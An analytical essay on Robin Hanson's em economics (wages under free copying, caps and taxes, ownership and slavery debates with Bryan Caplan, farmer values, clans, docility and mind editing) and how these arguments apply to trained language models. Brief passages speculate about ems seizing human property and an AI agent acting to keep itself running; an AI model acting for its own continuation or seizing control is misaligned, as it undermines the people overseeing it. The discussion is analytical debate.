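| Rule | Clients pay per hour | Left after tax | Hours bought, compared with before ems |
|---|---|---|---|
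| Free copying | $2.50 | $2.50 | 24 times |
| Cap on hours | $20 | $20 | 3 times |
| $5 tax per hour | $7.50 | $2.50 | 8 times |

Under the cap, each hour brings in $17.50 more than it costs, and the permit holder gets the difference. An em who holds her own permit is comfortable, but if a firm holds it, the firm gets rich and the em may be no better off. The tax makes em labour three times as expensive without making any em richer, because people keep making copies until the after-tax wage falls to the cost of running a copy.

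If politicians felt they had to act, Hanson preferred a tax to a ban, with the proceeds going to people who would otherwise lose from the arrival of ems. He noted that if every copy counts as a person, such a tax takes money from the poor to give to the relatively rich. He thought a ban would mostly cause delay, because without a world government or strong treaties another country would go ahead.

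In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson argues that a minimum wage would also give people a reason to enslave ems. If an em costs $10 a year to run and the law holds its wage at $100, anyone who secretly runs a stolen copy can keep $90. He cites Paul Krugman's argument that Russian landowners tied peasants to the land in the sixteenth century because land had become plentiful and free peasants could have demanded far more than the cost of their keep. Hanson would let wages fall until slavery isn't worth the trouble. That would probably reduce the theft of ems, but only by leaving them to earn little more than they cost to run, and a thief would still save the cost of training.

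### What the argument assumes

The wage falls this far only if copying is cheap, sellers compete, and the law lets people make as many copies as they like. The hardware must be cheap too, because a shortage of chips or electricity would raise *h* for everyone. In the Econlib passage, Hanson adds that enough ems must be willing to copy themselves and that they must not have organised to avoid competing. The workers' own wishes matter only here, and a few unusual people would be enough to meet this requirement.

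The price argument applies to trained models at least as well as to ems, because it doesn't require a brain or evolved responses to wealth. A developer who wants another copy of a language model loads the same weights onto more chips, without asking the model whether the copy's life would be worth living.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* makes a version of this argument for machines in general. In its growth model, computers at first do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, and human wages rise as computers improve. Once computers do most jobs, human wages can fall as fast as computer prices. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, from the research group Epoch AI, reaches a similar conclusion about AI that can do any human job. If such AI multiplies faster than factories and equipment, each worker has less equipment, and wages fall. New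 technology could offset this for a while by making labour more productive, but in the long run land and energy are likely to be the limits.

Competition is the assumption I expect to fail most often in ordinary markets. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes studies in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, both in laboratory games and in real markets. If AI agents come to set the price of AI labour, it might stay well above cost without any human having arranged it. Ems might keep prices high deliberately. In his 1994 paper, Hanson suggested that some families of copies would control prices by deciding centrally how many copies to make. But in a recent interview, Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he expected trade, money and capitalism to last indefinitely.

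### What AI work costs now

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $30 for reading a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. A lawyer who reads 250 words a minute would need fifty hours for that, so GPT-4 did an hour of the lawyer's reading for 60 cents, though it could not do a lawyer's job. Within two years, models at least as good cost a few per cent as much. As of mid-2026, Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling about fiftyfold a year for the median task, with a range from ninefold to several hundredfold. At the median rate, work that costs $100 this year would cost $2 next year and 4 cents the year after.

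Much of this is a fall in *h*, as chips improve and smaller models come to do what once required large ones. Competition leads sellers to pass these savings on to customers, whereas a seller without rivals could have kept them as profit.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Any company with enough chips can then sell those models' work without having to recover the cost of training, so the price should settle close to *h*. The developer of the best private model can charge much more until somebody else sells an equally good one. Hanson similarly thought that ems' labour might sell for well above the cost of one more copy, as software does, because somebody has to recover the cost of training.

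### A cheap worker and a poor worker

At $2.50 an hour, the emulated lawyer earns $30 in a 12-hour working day. She pays $24 a day for hardware and 60 cents for her share of the training, which leaves $5.40 for savings and everything else she wants. If her work drops to nine hours a day, she earns $22.50 and can no longer pay for her hardware. She then stops existing unless she can borrow or run at half speed, which costs about half as much.

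Hanson thinks this is less grim than it sounds. In passages that Caplan quotes on Econlib, he writes that poor ems need not suffer hunger, sickness or exhaustion, and that they could have excellent entertainment. Since most ems would be poor, poverty would also carry less shame than it does in a rich society. All of this could be true, and the lawyer would still have to work in order to go on existing. She remembers being human and well paid, so she may well mind. (Whether it would change her values is a further question.)

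A language model that does the same work for $2.50 an hour has no such budget. The customer pays the company that runs it, and the company pays for the chips. If the price drops to five cents, the company may lose money, but the model has no savings to use up and no bills to put off. If hardware costs $1 an hour, an em that is idle half the time must earn $2 for each hour it works. A model can work all day without rest, so $1 an hour covers its hardware. A trained model could therefore undercut an em already living at subsistence, even if their hardware cost the same.

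Most people also dislike work, and their pay has to make up for that. Hadfield and Koh note that developers can, at least in principle, design an AI agent's rewards so that it doesn't shirk. They warn economists against simply relabelling the human workers in their models as AI agents. Here the relabelling gives the right price for labour but misdescribes the worker's circumstances.

### Who would own the ems and their income

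The lawyer's budget assumes that she is free and keeps her pay, but as Hanson told io9, "supply and demand doesn't tell you who owns stuff". Caplan thinks most ems would be slaves.

The two economists at first agreed almost completely about intelligent machines, according to a 2011 Econlib post by Caplan. They expected wages to fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike, but humans to consume far more. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* quotes the explanation that humans would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, while robots would have to live on their wages. Caplan's slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who expected growing abundance, and Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to keep wages at subsistence. ThinkProgress objected that this meant plenty for capital and subsistence for labour, as Karl Marx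 had forecast. On this view, even a free AI that kept everything it earned would end up near subsistence.

By 2016 Hanson and Caplan disagreed about what brain emulations (ems) would own. In *The Age of Em*, humans start with all the wealth and stay rich, but their share of the total shrinks to a small fraction because they invest less well than ems and spend more of their returns. Caplan replied in *Hanson's Predictions* that "Humans own ems, ems own nothing."

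He also doubted that free ems would leave human property alone. On Econlib he calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing everything, the chance would be about 40% per human year. That figure requires about a hundred generations per human year, or 2,500 to 3,000 years of em experience. Ems running at a thousand times human speed would fit only 35 to 40 generations into a year, which lowers the chance to about 17%. The calculation also treats every generation as deciding afresh, although people seldom reconsider laws that everyone relies on.

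Caplan (2016) gave several reasons to expect slavery. Most people, and therefore most legal systems, wouldn't regard ems as human. Humans would choose which brains to copy and could pick docile ones. He also thought that the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that employers don't know what each worker can do. Employers could find this out for an em by making a few dozen copies, threatening them with death, and seeing how much they achieved. They could then punish any other copy that did less.

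A reader, Peter McCluskey, replied that such supervision would be very hard at em speeds. An owner who checked on his workers once a day would leave them alone for about three of their years at a time.

In his post *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson objected that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. He expects the volunteers to be highly paid people at the peak of their careers, living in a world that forbids slavery.

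Hanson's longer reply, *The Future of Slavery*, divides ownership of a worker into control over the worker's pain, actions and income. A galley slave's owner controlled all three. Slaves in skilled or household work often had some discretion and kept part of what they earned, and debtors may be free to choose their jobs as long as they make their payments. Hanson argues that threats and close control suit simple work, and that most em jobs would be too complex for them. A lender could get most of what a slave owner could, and the worker would be better motivated.

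The historical part of this reply is less reliable. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, called it "a bit too quick" and said some of its statements were wrong. For example, Hanson had put slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South, but in the 1860 census they were about a third of the people in the slave states. Slavery can therefore be much more common than he suggested, which helps Caplan's case, though plantation slavery is still poor evidence about work in a law office.

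If copying is unrestricted, less money depends on this dispute than either of them implies. Of the lawyer's $2.50, $2 goes to whoever supplies the hardware, whether she is a slave or free. Her owner could take at most 50 cents, and 5 cents of that would repay her training. Humans who wanted to stay rich would do better to own chips, power stations and land than ems. If the law limits copying, ownership matters a great deal, because an em's owner could take $17.50 an hour or more.

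Ownership also affects whether a low wage makes the worker feel poor. A free em notices every cut in pay. An enslaved em's living conditions are up to its owner, so a fall in the price of its work might not affect it. The owner could also keep it frightened and deprived while its work sold for a high price. Low wages therefore make workers feel scarcity only if they keep their income and care about it.

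Hanson's point about volunteers does not apply to trained models, because developers did not need volunteers to create them. The law already treats these models much as Caplan expects it to treat ems. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* explains that AI systems are property, so AI companies would own the labour of even much more capable systems. The legal scholar Peter Salib called this the default regime in the AXRP podcast episode *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) and argued that it probably makes a catastrophe more likely.

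Legislators could let AIs own property and demand wages. Assadi proposes this in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), so that AIs have something to lose if property in general becomes insecure. Hanson gives much the same reason why ems might leave human retirees alone. But if anyone could still copy a model freely, its right to demand wages would bring it little more than its running costs. It could then run out of money, as an em could, and whether it minded would depend on how its developers had trained it.

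## Would poor ems return to farmer values?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects ems to care more about honour, order, hierarchy, religion and work than people in rich countries do now, and less about sharing, consensus, travel, leisure and variety. Only their attitudes to sex would stay close to those of foragers. Their other values would mostly be those of farmers, which he expects to return because ems will be poor. This forecast depends more directly on a link between wealth and values than any other in the book.

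He first made the argument in a 2010 blog post and repeated it in the book. It goes roughly like this:

1. Most ems earn little more than it costs to keep them running.
2. Life as an em requires behaviour that would feel strange to a forager.
3. Social pressure backed by fear works better on poor people than on rich ones.
4. A low income affects an em's copied brain in the way that poverty affected a farmer's brain.
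5. Ems will therefore tend to hold farmer values.

Hanson takes premise 4 for granted. Bryan Caplan complained on Econlib in 2016 that Hanson consistently treats ems as fully human without saying so, and this premise is a good example of that.

In his 2010 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubted that the habits of either foragers or farmers would suit the distant future, but he thought farming had at least found ways to push people quickly into strange, unnatural behaviour. Em societies could reuse those methods, such as religion and honour, without the farmer's love of land or sexual monogamy. Religious ems, for instance, might more readily accept deletion when a more efficient version became available. A commenter doubted this, arguing that religious people are less accepting of death than their reputation suggests and may also worry about damnation.

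Hanson states the forecast cautiously. In the book he writes that ems may turn out more conservative, and in the post that low incomes "might help" fear-based norms to gain traction. He describes the book's conclusions in general as educated and often weak guesses. Fitch reports in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson, that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. That figure is not much help in judging any single claim, because a forecast with hundreds of parts can be mostly right and still almost certainly contain a mistake. Hanson's chapter summaries leave out the "may", so anyone who reads only those will think he is more confident than he is.

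### How poor a poor em would be

The emulated lawyer in the earlier wage example earns $30 for a twelve-hour day and spends $24 of it on hardware. In his Bayesian Investor review, *The Age of Em* (2016), Peter McCluskey asks whether em wages would be 50% above subsistence or only 1%. He thinks Hanson hints at 50%, and he worries that short versions of the book will hide the difference.

How frightened an em should be depends heavily on how far its wage exceeds the cost of subsistence. If hardware is the whole of that cost, a wage 50% above it would let the lawyer cut her twelve-hour day to eight hours and still cover her subsistence. At 1% above, she could stop only seven minutes early. Hanson allows a wider gap in his chapter summaries, where he puts almost all wages within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. At four times the cost, three hours of work would pay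 for the lawyer's day. So premise 1 is plausible, but it covers both ems who could be ruined by one bad morning and ems who merely have to be careful.

McCluskey also disputes the claim that wealth per em will fall greatly. He thinks one could just as plausibly describe ems as richer than today's humans but with high living expenses, and that no objective unit of value would settle the matter. In his view this affects only whether ems deserve charity, but it also affects the forecast of farmer values. An economist can measure the lawyer's pay in dollars, comforts or hours of existence, but the lawyer's brain will respond to whatever human brains evolved to respond to.

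Most of what a poor em experiences would not look like poverty. Ems feel no intense hunger, cold or pain, and they never have to clean or take medicine. They spend their leisure in beautiful virtual places, with bodies to match. They also remember more leisure than they have. Suppose an em takes a day off and then splits into a thousand copies, each of which works for eight hours and ends. Only 24 of their 8,024 total hours are leisure, about 0.3%, yet every copy remembers just having a whole day off.

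### What would make an em feel poor?

Humans might have evolved to respond to several different signs of poverty. Ems would encounter some of them but not others.

| Possible sign of poverty | What a typical em would encounter | Likely effect on its values |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | Pay not far above the cost of existing | Toward farmer values |
| Hunger, cold and pain | None, unless it chooses them | Toward forager values |
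| Insecurity | Little illness or assault, but its hardware stops if nobody pays | Unclear |
| Low rank | About the same pay as everyone else, and membership of a famous clan | Probably small |

We have a little historical evidence about which of these matters. Hanson notes in the book that rich elites in farming societies often went back to forager-like habits in leisure, art, sex and fertility. These elites had high incomes, high rank and enough to eat, but medicine could do almost nothing for them, and many of their children died. If the nearness of death holds people to farmer values, it should have held the elites to them too. We can't tell from their example whether income, rank or freedom from hunger mattered, because they had all three.

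Chen (2008), in *Club Goods and Group Identity*, used a financial crisis in Indonesia to estimate how losing money affects religious practice. Between 1997 and 1998, the currency fell from 2,400 to 16,000 to the dollar, and food prices rose to about 2.6 times their earlier level. Chen studied 8,140 households that the census bureau had followed before and after. The crisis hurt government employees, whose salaries hardly moved, much more than families with wet rice land, because the price of rice soared. Chen used this difference to separate the effect of losing money from other differences between devout families and the rest.

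A household became about 2% more likely to increase its attendance at communal Koran study for every dollar that its monthly non-food spending per person fell. The average household cut this spending by $4.70, from $7.34. Deaths in the family, including infant deaths, had no such effect. The effect of losing money was roughly 80% smaller where households could get credit.

These results fit a worry about how to pay for things, but they fit the fear of death poorly. Chen explains them by arguing that religious groups act as insurers. In his model, each household puts part of its income into a common pool and draws from it in proportion to the fraction of its income it gave. Suppose one household has an income of 10 and another has 100, and both put in a fifth. They get equal shares of the pool, so the poor household ends up with 19. If it becomes more devout and puts in two fifths, it ends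 up with 22. The household that lost money gains by becoming more religious, while shaming and other sanctions stop the luckier one from leaving.

Auriol, Lassébie and colleagues, in *God insures those who pay?*, tested the same idea with an experiment in Ghana. They enrolled randomly chosen members of a Pentecostal church in a commercial funeral insurance policy, then asked them to divide money between themselves and religious causes. The insured members gave significantly less to their own church than members who were only told about the policy. The insurance hadn't changed their incomes or ranks, so they most likely gave less because they felt more secure.

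Neither study shows that the brain has an inherited response to poverty. A household that needs help has a sensible reason to join the group that provides it, and anyone in need who can think about money would have the same reason. People who take part in a religion may come to believe in it, especially children. Chen found that families who lost money were more likely to switch a child to an Islamic school, although those schools charged more. But any beliefs the child picked up there would be learned culture.

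If insecurity is what matters, ems may be less like poor farmers than their wages suggest. Hanson expects each clan to help its members, so an em who loses her job would have support. She can also slow down to cut her expenses, which a farmer whose harvest failed could not do. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so at a thousandth of normal speed the lawyer's hardware would cost 2.4 cents a day. The $5.40 she has left over from one working day would keep her running for 225 days, which would feel to her like about five and a half hours.

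Ems do face dangers of their own. Somebody might steal a copy of the lawyer's mind and torture it, and a revolution could end every em in the city, including the slow ones. Someone facing such dangers could well demand loyalty and order. But ems would face these dangers at any wage, so the dangers would come from being software rather than from being poor.

The link between wealth and values might also depend on childhood. If growing up secure permanently fixes people's values, an em's present income hardly matters. Hanson expects the first ems to be copies of highly paid people at the peak of their careers. Later ems might grow up as ems, but a clan can spread the cost of one childhood over a huge number of copies, and Hanson compares em children to celebrities. Almost every poor em would then remember a well-funded childhood. He also expects that childhood to include plenty of hard work,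 so it wouldn't necessarily make ems fond of leisure.

### Frightened of what, and conforming to what?

Hanson's 2010 account of fear, on Overcoming Bias, was specifically about fear of death and relied on experiments that reminded people of their own death. The replication in 21 laboratories failed, and *Managing the Terror of Publication Bias* (2025), a review of over 600 of these studies, concludes that some found real effects, but that the effects vary greatly, most of the studies were too small, and many individual results may be spurious. It advises future researchers to assume a correlation of 0.18, which would explain about 3% of the variation between people.

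Even a strong effect would transfer poorly to ems, because Hanson expects them to fear death less than humans do, since an em that ends after a short task leaves behind others who share nearly all its memories. He also expects employers to favour calm people, so ems would be less neurotic than average. In the 2017 version of his theory, on Overcoming Bias, people who are less prone to fear are quicker to trust open discussion and to relax their demands for conformity. A city of calm ems with little fear of death should therefore lean toward forager values, and low wages would have to outweigh that.

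Another reason fear might not lead to farmer values is that, in the experiments Hanson cited, frightened people defended the norms they already had. Those norms were often conservative, but the mechanism doesn't require that. The first ems would come from rich societies in which many successful people are secular and tolerant. Poverty and fear might make ems copied from such people stricter about equality and consent without making them more religious.

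Farmers had strict rules about sex, and Hanson doesn't expect ems to revive them. This makes sense if ems keep only the farmer norms that are useful to them, since ems don't need sex to reproduce. But if poverty triggers an inherited set of farmer attitudes, the sexual ones should come back with the rest. Hanson could answer that in his 2010 theory, society supplies the norms and fear only makes people obey them. That is a good answer, but it means that inherited psychology explains only the obedience, and what ems believe depends on their culture.

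Premise 2 depends less on fear than it seems to. Em work would be strange to a forager, with long hours, close monitoring and many copies that end by evening, but people can do strange work without believing it is good. Hanson says office workers today put up with being ranked and ordered about for their pay. An em who stops existing when she stops working has an even stronger reason to put up with this, and she could obey her boss all day while thinking hierarchy is bad.

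### Changing people's values or choosing people who have them

Ems could end up with farmer values even if poverty didn't change anyone's values, because employers decide whom to copy and might prefer people who already hold farmer values. Hanson predicts this kind of selection elsewhere in the book. He expects ems to be married, religious, conscientious and gritty because such people are more productive.

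Suppose a fifth of workers are devout, and in each round of copying employers make twice as many copies of a devout worker as of anyone else. The devout share rises to a third after one round, half after two and two thirds after three, although no single em has become more religious. This requires only that employers can choose which workers to copy and that copies keep the values of the original. It doesn't require ems to respond to wealth at all. It is less certain that devout people work better. If their productivity comes more from their congregations than from their beliefs, employers would have to copy the congregations too.

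The love of work has an even simpler explanation, which is that the people copied would already be hard workers. Hanson expects nearly all ems to be copies of about a thousand people, who would be as able and focused as Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state. A billionaire who works seventy hours a week doesn't do it because she is poor, and her copy will probably work just as hard at any wage. Age adds to the effect, since most ems would have lived for at least fifty subjective years and Hanson expects older ems to be more conscientious.

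Selection also weakens the original argument. If employers choose people who enjoy long hours and don't mind ending a copy, em life won't feel strange to those ems, and they won't need religion or fear to accept it. The better employers get at choosing such people, the less poverty will affect ems' values.

Hanson's later writing gives selection a larger role. In his 2026 post on Overcoming Bias, he attributes the modern drift toward forager ways partly to people feeling rich and safe and partly to weak selection among cultures. He expects more competition in an em economy, so groups with farmer-like norms might win out there regardless of how their members feel about their pay. In the 2017 post, he observed that conservatives tend to hold jobs where the aim is to avoid bad outcomes, while liberals tend to hold jobs where a few great successes matter most. Em employers would mostly want workers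 whose output hardly varies, which gives them another reason to pick conservatives.

An em society could measure how much each process contributes by making two copies of one em, giving one copy enough capital to live on, and having the other work for a subsistence wage. If the poor copy became more religious or dutiful than the rich one over the following years, poverty would be the cause, since both began with the same brain, memories and beliefs. Economists who study lotteries have to compare people who are much less alike. Judging by the effects of lotteries and cash payments on humans, the copies would probably come to disagree about taxes and little else.

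Ems with farmer-like values are fairly plausible, but mostly because employers would choose them. The argument that poverty would change ems' values is weak, even though it fits ems better than other kinds of minds.

### Replacing the em with a trained model

If a language model does the lawyer's job, the part of Premise 1 about price still holds, because the price of the work can fall close to the cost of the hardware, just as it does for an em. The part about poverty doesn't apply to an ordinary commercial model, because it has no income. Asking whether a model is poor makes sense only if somebody gives it money of its own and lets that money run out.

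Premise 2 describes trained models very well, but it gives no reason for farmer norms to return. Developers run thousands of copies of a model at once, end each copy's work when its task is done, and retire the whole model when they have a better one. Any forager would find this strange. Hanson's argument depends on the worker finding it strange too, so that society has to overcome some resistance. A trained model never lived in a band and inherited no taste for doing so. It might pick up something like reluctance from human writing, but developers can train against that directly, without having to preach to the model or frighten it.

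Premise 3, that pressure works better on the poor, has no clear meaning for most models, because there is no rich version of the model to compare with a poor one. A researcher could create the comparison by giving one copy of an agent a large budget and another copy a small one, telling each that it will shut down when its money runs out, and checking which follows group norms more closely. Even if the poorer copy conformed more, it might only be reproducing how poor people behave in its training text.

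Premise 4, the step from low income to a copied brain's response, fails outright for trained models because they contain no copied brain. Of the signs of poverty in the table, a model can't experience hunger the way a body does, but it may encounter low income, insecurity and low rank, mostly as statements in its input. An em would already know what those statements should mean to it, whereas a model's reaction depends on its training.

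The conclusion could still be partly true of trained models, because selection can favour some farmer values even if these premises are all false. Developers and customers choose models much as employers would choose ems, and they like models that work hard, follow instructions and control themselves, all of which farmers valued too. But they have no obvious reason to favour piety, honour or marriage. An employer who copies a devout human worker gets the religion along with the diligence, because both are in the same brain, whereas a developer can reward diligence by itself. Other attitudes might come with it if they often accompany diligence in human writing, though developers could notice them and train them away.

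The insurance argument also carries over, and it might apply to AI agents better than the argument from fear does. An agent that owned money, paid for its own hardware and risked shutting down after a run of bad luck would be poor in the ordinary sense. If it wanted to keep running, it would have the same reason as Chen's Indonesian households to join a group whose members share income and punish anyone who holds back, and it wouldn't need an evolved brain to see the advantage. Such a group might demand loyalty and regular sacrifices, as many religions do. But access to credit removed most of the effect in Indonesia, and an agent might find it easier to borrow because a lender could inspect its whole record.

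## Clans, status and short-lived copies: how human must the workers be?

An em would start out in a group that insures its members, so she wouldn't need to look for one. Hanson expects her to spend her life among copies of herself and of about a thousand other people. He predicts how they would get along mostly by asking what humans would do in the same position. That works only if ems keep human motives, and Bryan Caplan thinks employers would remove most of those motives before putting any ems to work.

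### Clan, speed, team and spur

An em's clan is all the copies descended from the same scanned person. Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people now trust their families, or even an identical twin. A clan could therefore borrow money, bargain over wages and buy goods for all its members, and courts could hold it liable for what its members did. It would also advise them, using records of how huge numbers of nearly identical people had fared in the same job or marriage.

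A clan's unity would depend partly on the human trait of loyalty to kin. Hanson assumes that it will extend to copies and grow stronger with similarity, but this is untested because nobody has ever had a copy. Two copies of an emulated lawyer would share a childhood but might still dislike each other, especially if they wanted the same job. Self-interest would also help hold a clan together. If one copy embezzled, clients would reasonably suspect the others, so every copy would have a selfish reason to keep the rest honest.

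Speed would be a sign of rank. Running faster costs more, and Hanson expects speeds to cluster in classes, each about eight times as fast as the one below. Faster ems would more often be bosses, own more and occupy the best locations, all of which people already associate with high status. Here he assumes that ems notice marks of rank, defer to those who have them and care about their own. But employers would run managers fast even without that deference, because a fast manager can supervise more people as long as they follow instructions.

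Employers would usually copy whole teams rather than single workers. Hanson expects team members in the largest job markets to be created together, socialise mainly with one another, and end or retire together. They would take most of their pride in the team, since perhaps a billion others share their talents but only a few share their colleagues. This assumes that workers get attached to a small group they see every day, as humans ordinarily do. It is probably the safest of these assumptions, because the members of a copied team would already know each other.

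At any moment, most ems would be spurs, short-lived copies that do a task of a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed. Spurs save employers the cost of rest. An hour of the lawyer's work takes $2 of hardware because she rests for half the day, while a spur that works straight through and then ends needs only $1. Hanson estimates the saving at a factor of two or three, but whatever a spur learned is lost when it ends.

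The lawyer has to agree to this. Hanson thinks ems would ask themselves "Do I want to remember this?" rather than whether to die. That requires her to count another copy's future as her own. Many people don't think this way, but in the Slate Star Codex review, Scott Alexander points out that those who do would volunteer, and the others would fall behind economically.

A harder problem is that she agrees at nine in the morning, and the spur may have changed her mind by the time she is due to end at one. By then she has four hours of experience that no other copy will remember. Letting her retire at a slow speed instead would be cheap, since one hour's pay would keep her running for more than three months at a thousandth of normal speed.

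### Caplan's robot-like ems

On Econlib in 2016, Caplan objected mainly that Hanson infers what ems would be like from typical humans, even though Hanson expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asked why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who would serve without complaint. If they did, he thought, most of the details in Hanson's book would be roughly the opposite of what happened.

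Caplan argues in *Robin's Turing Test* that the motive for making ems docile would be profit, since owners needn't spend anything on frightening docile slaves. Slaveholders sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" for the same reason. Science fiction is full of humans engineered to be model slaves, and Caplan considers brain emulation a quicker way to get them. He doesn't expect sympathy to prevent this, since he thinks people would treat ems worse than they treat animals, and more like characters in a video game.

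Hanson summarized Caplan's view as the claim that all ems would be slaves with no human personality. Caplan replied that a large majority would be slaves, with "little human personality". This weaker claim is easier to defend and has the same main implication. Caplan writes in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that the difference between ems and other AIs will be modest, and that talking about ems' love lives and religiosity is silly. If he is right, ems' origin as copies of people hardly matters for most of Hanson's social forecasts.

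### Five random pages

Caplan estimated that at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong if employers copied robot-like people and enslaved them. Hanson thought docility mattered much less than that, and challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan limited himself to the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and a random number generator gave him pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336. In *Hanson's Predictions* he quoted 23 passages from them and commented on each. His comments sort the claims roughly as follows:

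| Caplan's view | Claims |
|---|---|
| Survives robot-like ems | The em economy grows faster than ours; firms copy whole productive teams; larger cities allow more social complexity; workers in mass and niche markets lead different lives; ems stay loyal to brands; humans live like retirees; few humans can earn wages |
| Fails if ems are robot-like or own nothing | Products become less varied; nations merge around a few huge cities; ems take comfort in knowing that upsetting events were part of the clan's plan; large clans supply mass markets; members of large clans feel secure in their identity; copies feel like one person and avoid open disagreement; each clan keeps a recognisable look; ems plead temporary mental illness to escape duties; the human share of wealth shrinks |
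| Doubtful for other reasons | Dense cities speed up innovation; innovation comes in many small steps; good computer design protects ems from theft and disease; virtual meetings make cities larger; redistribution among retired humans does little harm to incentives; humans can only watch the em economy |
| No view | How copied teams share parks and neighbourhoods |

The claims that survive are mostly about growth, copying and human wages, while those that fail are mostly about how ems feel toward their clans, their copies and themselves. Nine of the passages came from pages 241 and 304, which deal with these feelings. Caplan rejected six because he expects robot-like ems, had no view on one, and accepted the other two as "Very vague, but ok." He was probably too generous about one of those two, brand loyalty, which does seem to need a human consumer. He thought the forecast that humans would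 be comfortable retirees was more plausible with robot-like ems, since they wouldn't rob anyone.

Caplan lowered his estimate to 80% wrong, though he admitted he didn't know how to score the exercise. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four passages he thought Caplan had misread, couldn't judge, or disputed only over a word. Caplan had rejected 12 of the remaining 19, or 63%. Six of those rejections rested on the premise that ems would be robot-like, and Hanson calculated that without it Caplan would have found him only 31% wrong.

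The 31% assumes that Caplan would have accepted all six of those claims if he had expected human-like ems. Excluding them, he rejected 6 of 13, or 46%. Two of the remaining disagreements, about product variety and the human share of wealth, also depend on ems being robot-like or owning nothing. Counting those two as accepted, along with the original six, lowers the figure to 21%. The percentages mean little with such a small sample and so many ways to count. But the two economists agree fairly well about which claims depend on workers being human-like, and those claims call for the most caution when applied to a trained model.

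### Are the best workers docile?

Hanson and Caplan agree that competition would favour the ems that got the most work done. Hanson therefore looks at the most productive people alive. In his reply to the page test, he wrote that none of those he knows is remotely robot-like. None of the dozens of articles he had used about what makes workers productive recommended being robot-like either, and he asked Caplan to name a single group of robot-like workers.

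Hanson discusses personality research further in *The Future of Slavery*. Psychologists count docility as part of passivity, which correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and also with agreeableness and a lack of openness to new things. Of these, only agreeableness generally helps at work. Hanson looked at slave prices in the American South and found no data on docility, but he did find that buyers paid more for artisan skills and for a guarantee that the slave would not run away. The higher price for the guarantee somewhat supports Caplan's view, because a slave who won't run away is docile in the way that matters most to an owner.

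Even if ems were more submissive than people today, Hanson thinks we could still understand them by analogy. On Overcoming Bias, he notes that between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. Historians still explain their behaviour much as they explain ours.

Caplan objected, in a reply to Hanson, that the research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists produced a bomb quickly under threat of death. Past owners had to set quotas blindly, and an owner who executed everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have killed nine tenths of his workforce. An em's owner could avoid that by testing copies first.

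This is a reasonable argument that fear can motivate skilled workers, but not that they would be robot-like. The Soviet weapons physicists had personalities. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, became the country's best-known dissident. Threats worked on such people because they loved their families and wanted to live.

Simple arithmetic also suggests that selection alone wouldn't remove human personality. Choosing a thousand people out of eight billion means choosing one in eight million. If ability follows a normal curve, the least able of the thousand is about 5.2 standard deviations above average. If ability and docility have a correlation of *r*, people at that level of ability will be, on average, 5.2 × *r* standard deviations more docile than the general population. A correlation of 0.1 would make them about half a standard deviation more docile, a barely noticeable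 difference, and a negative correlation would make them less docile.

Owners could select for docility directly, but they would have to give up some ability to get it. If the two traits are unrelated and owners weigh them equally, selecting one person in eight million would typically yield someone about 3.6 standard deviations above average in each trait, or roughly one in 7,500. That person would be far less able than someone selected for ability alone, and would still have friends, grudges and personal tastes. So selection might give Caplan unusually obliging ems, but he needs owners who can edit minds as well as choose them to get ems with almost no personality.

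### Editing the workers

Hanson assumes that by the time wages fall to subsistence, about a thousand useful "mind tweaks" will be available, but that brains are too complex for anyone to reorganise them more deeply. He expects these tweaks to weaken inclinations, such as those toward art, sex or parenting, without removing any large human capacity.

Alexander, a psychiatrist, expects much more than this. In the Slate Star Codex review he argues that many tweaks would resemble psychiatric drugs but be stronger and more precise. An em has no body to suffer side effects, and a technician could apply the drug to one small region of the brain. Research would also go far faster, because scientists could test each change on thousands of identical copies and reload any that died. Hanson had suggested that ems might suppress their sexuality to save time, and Alexander replied that a high enough dose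 of the antidepressant Paxil can already do that.

Alexander worries most about two edits. One is a permanent stimulant that keeps workers constantly focused on their jobs. The other is wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres. An employer who controlled that stimulation would have more power over an em than any slave owner has had over a slave. Public disgust might not stop either edit, because by Hanson's reasoning employers can ignore the 99% who object and copy the 1% who don't. Alexander sees "almost no interesting difference" between a fully edited em economy and one that consists entirely of algorithms trading with one another.

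Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that many habits that look wasteful are part of doing good work. Breaks raise output whether or not workers are motivated. Workers whose minds wander find problems and opportunities that nobody assigned, and those who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. He gave the example of Alexander, who held a demanding job, wrote long essays in his spare time, and probably wouldn't get more done on a drug that made him forget sex.

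Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman and colleagues gave healthy volunteers stimulants or a placebo and asked them to solve hard packing problems, which involved choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The volunteers put in more effort on the drugs, but the quality of that effort fell. But today's stimulants are crude compared with what Alexander has in mind. An employer with a thousand copies to test could also keep looking for a dose that helped.

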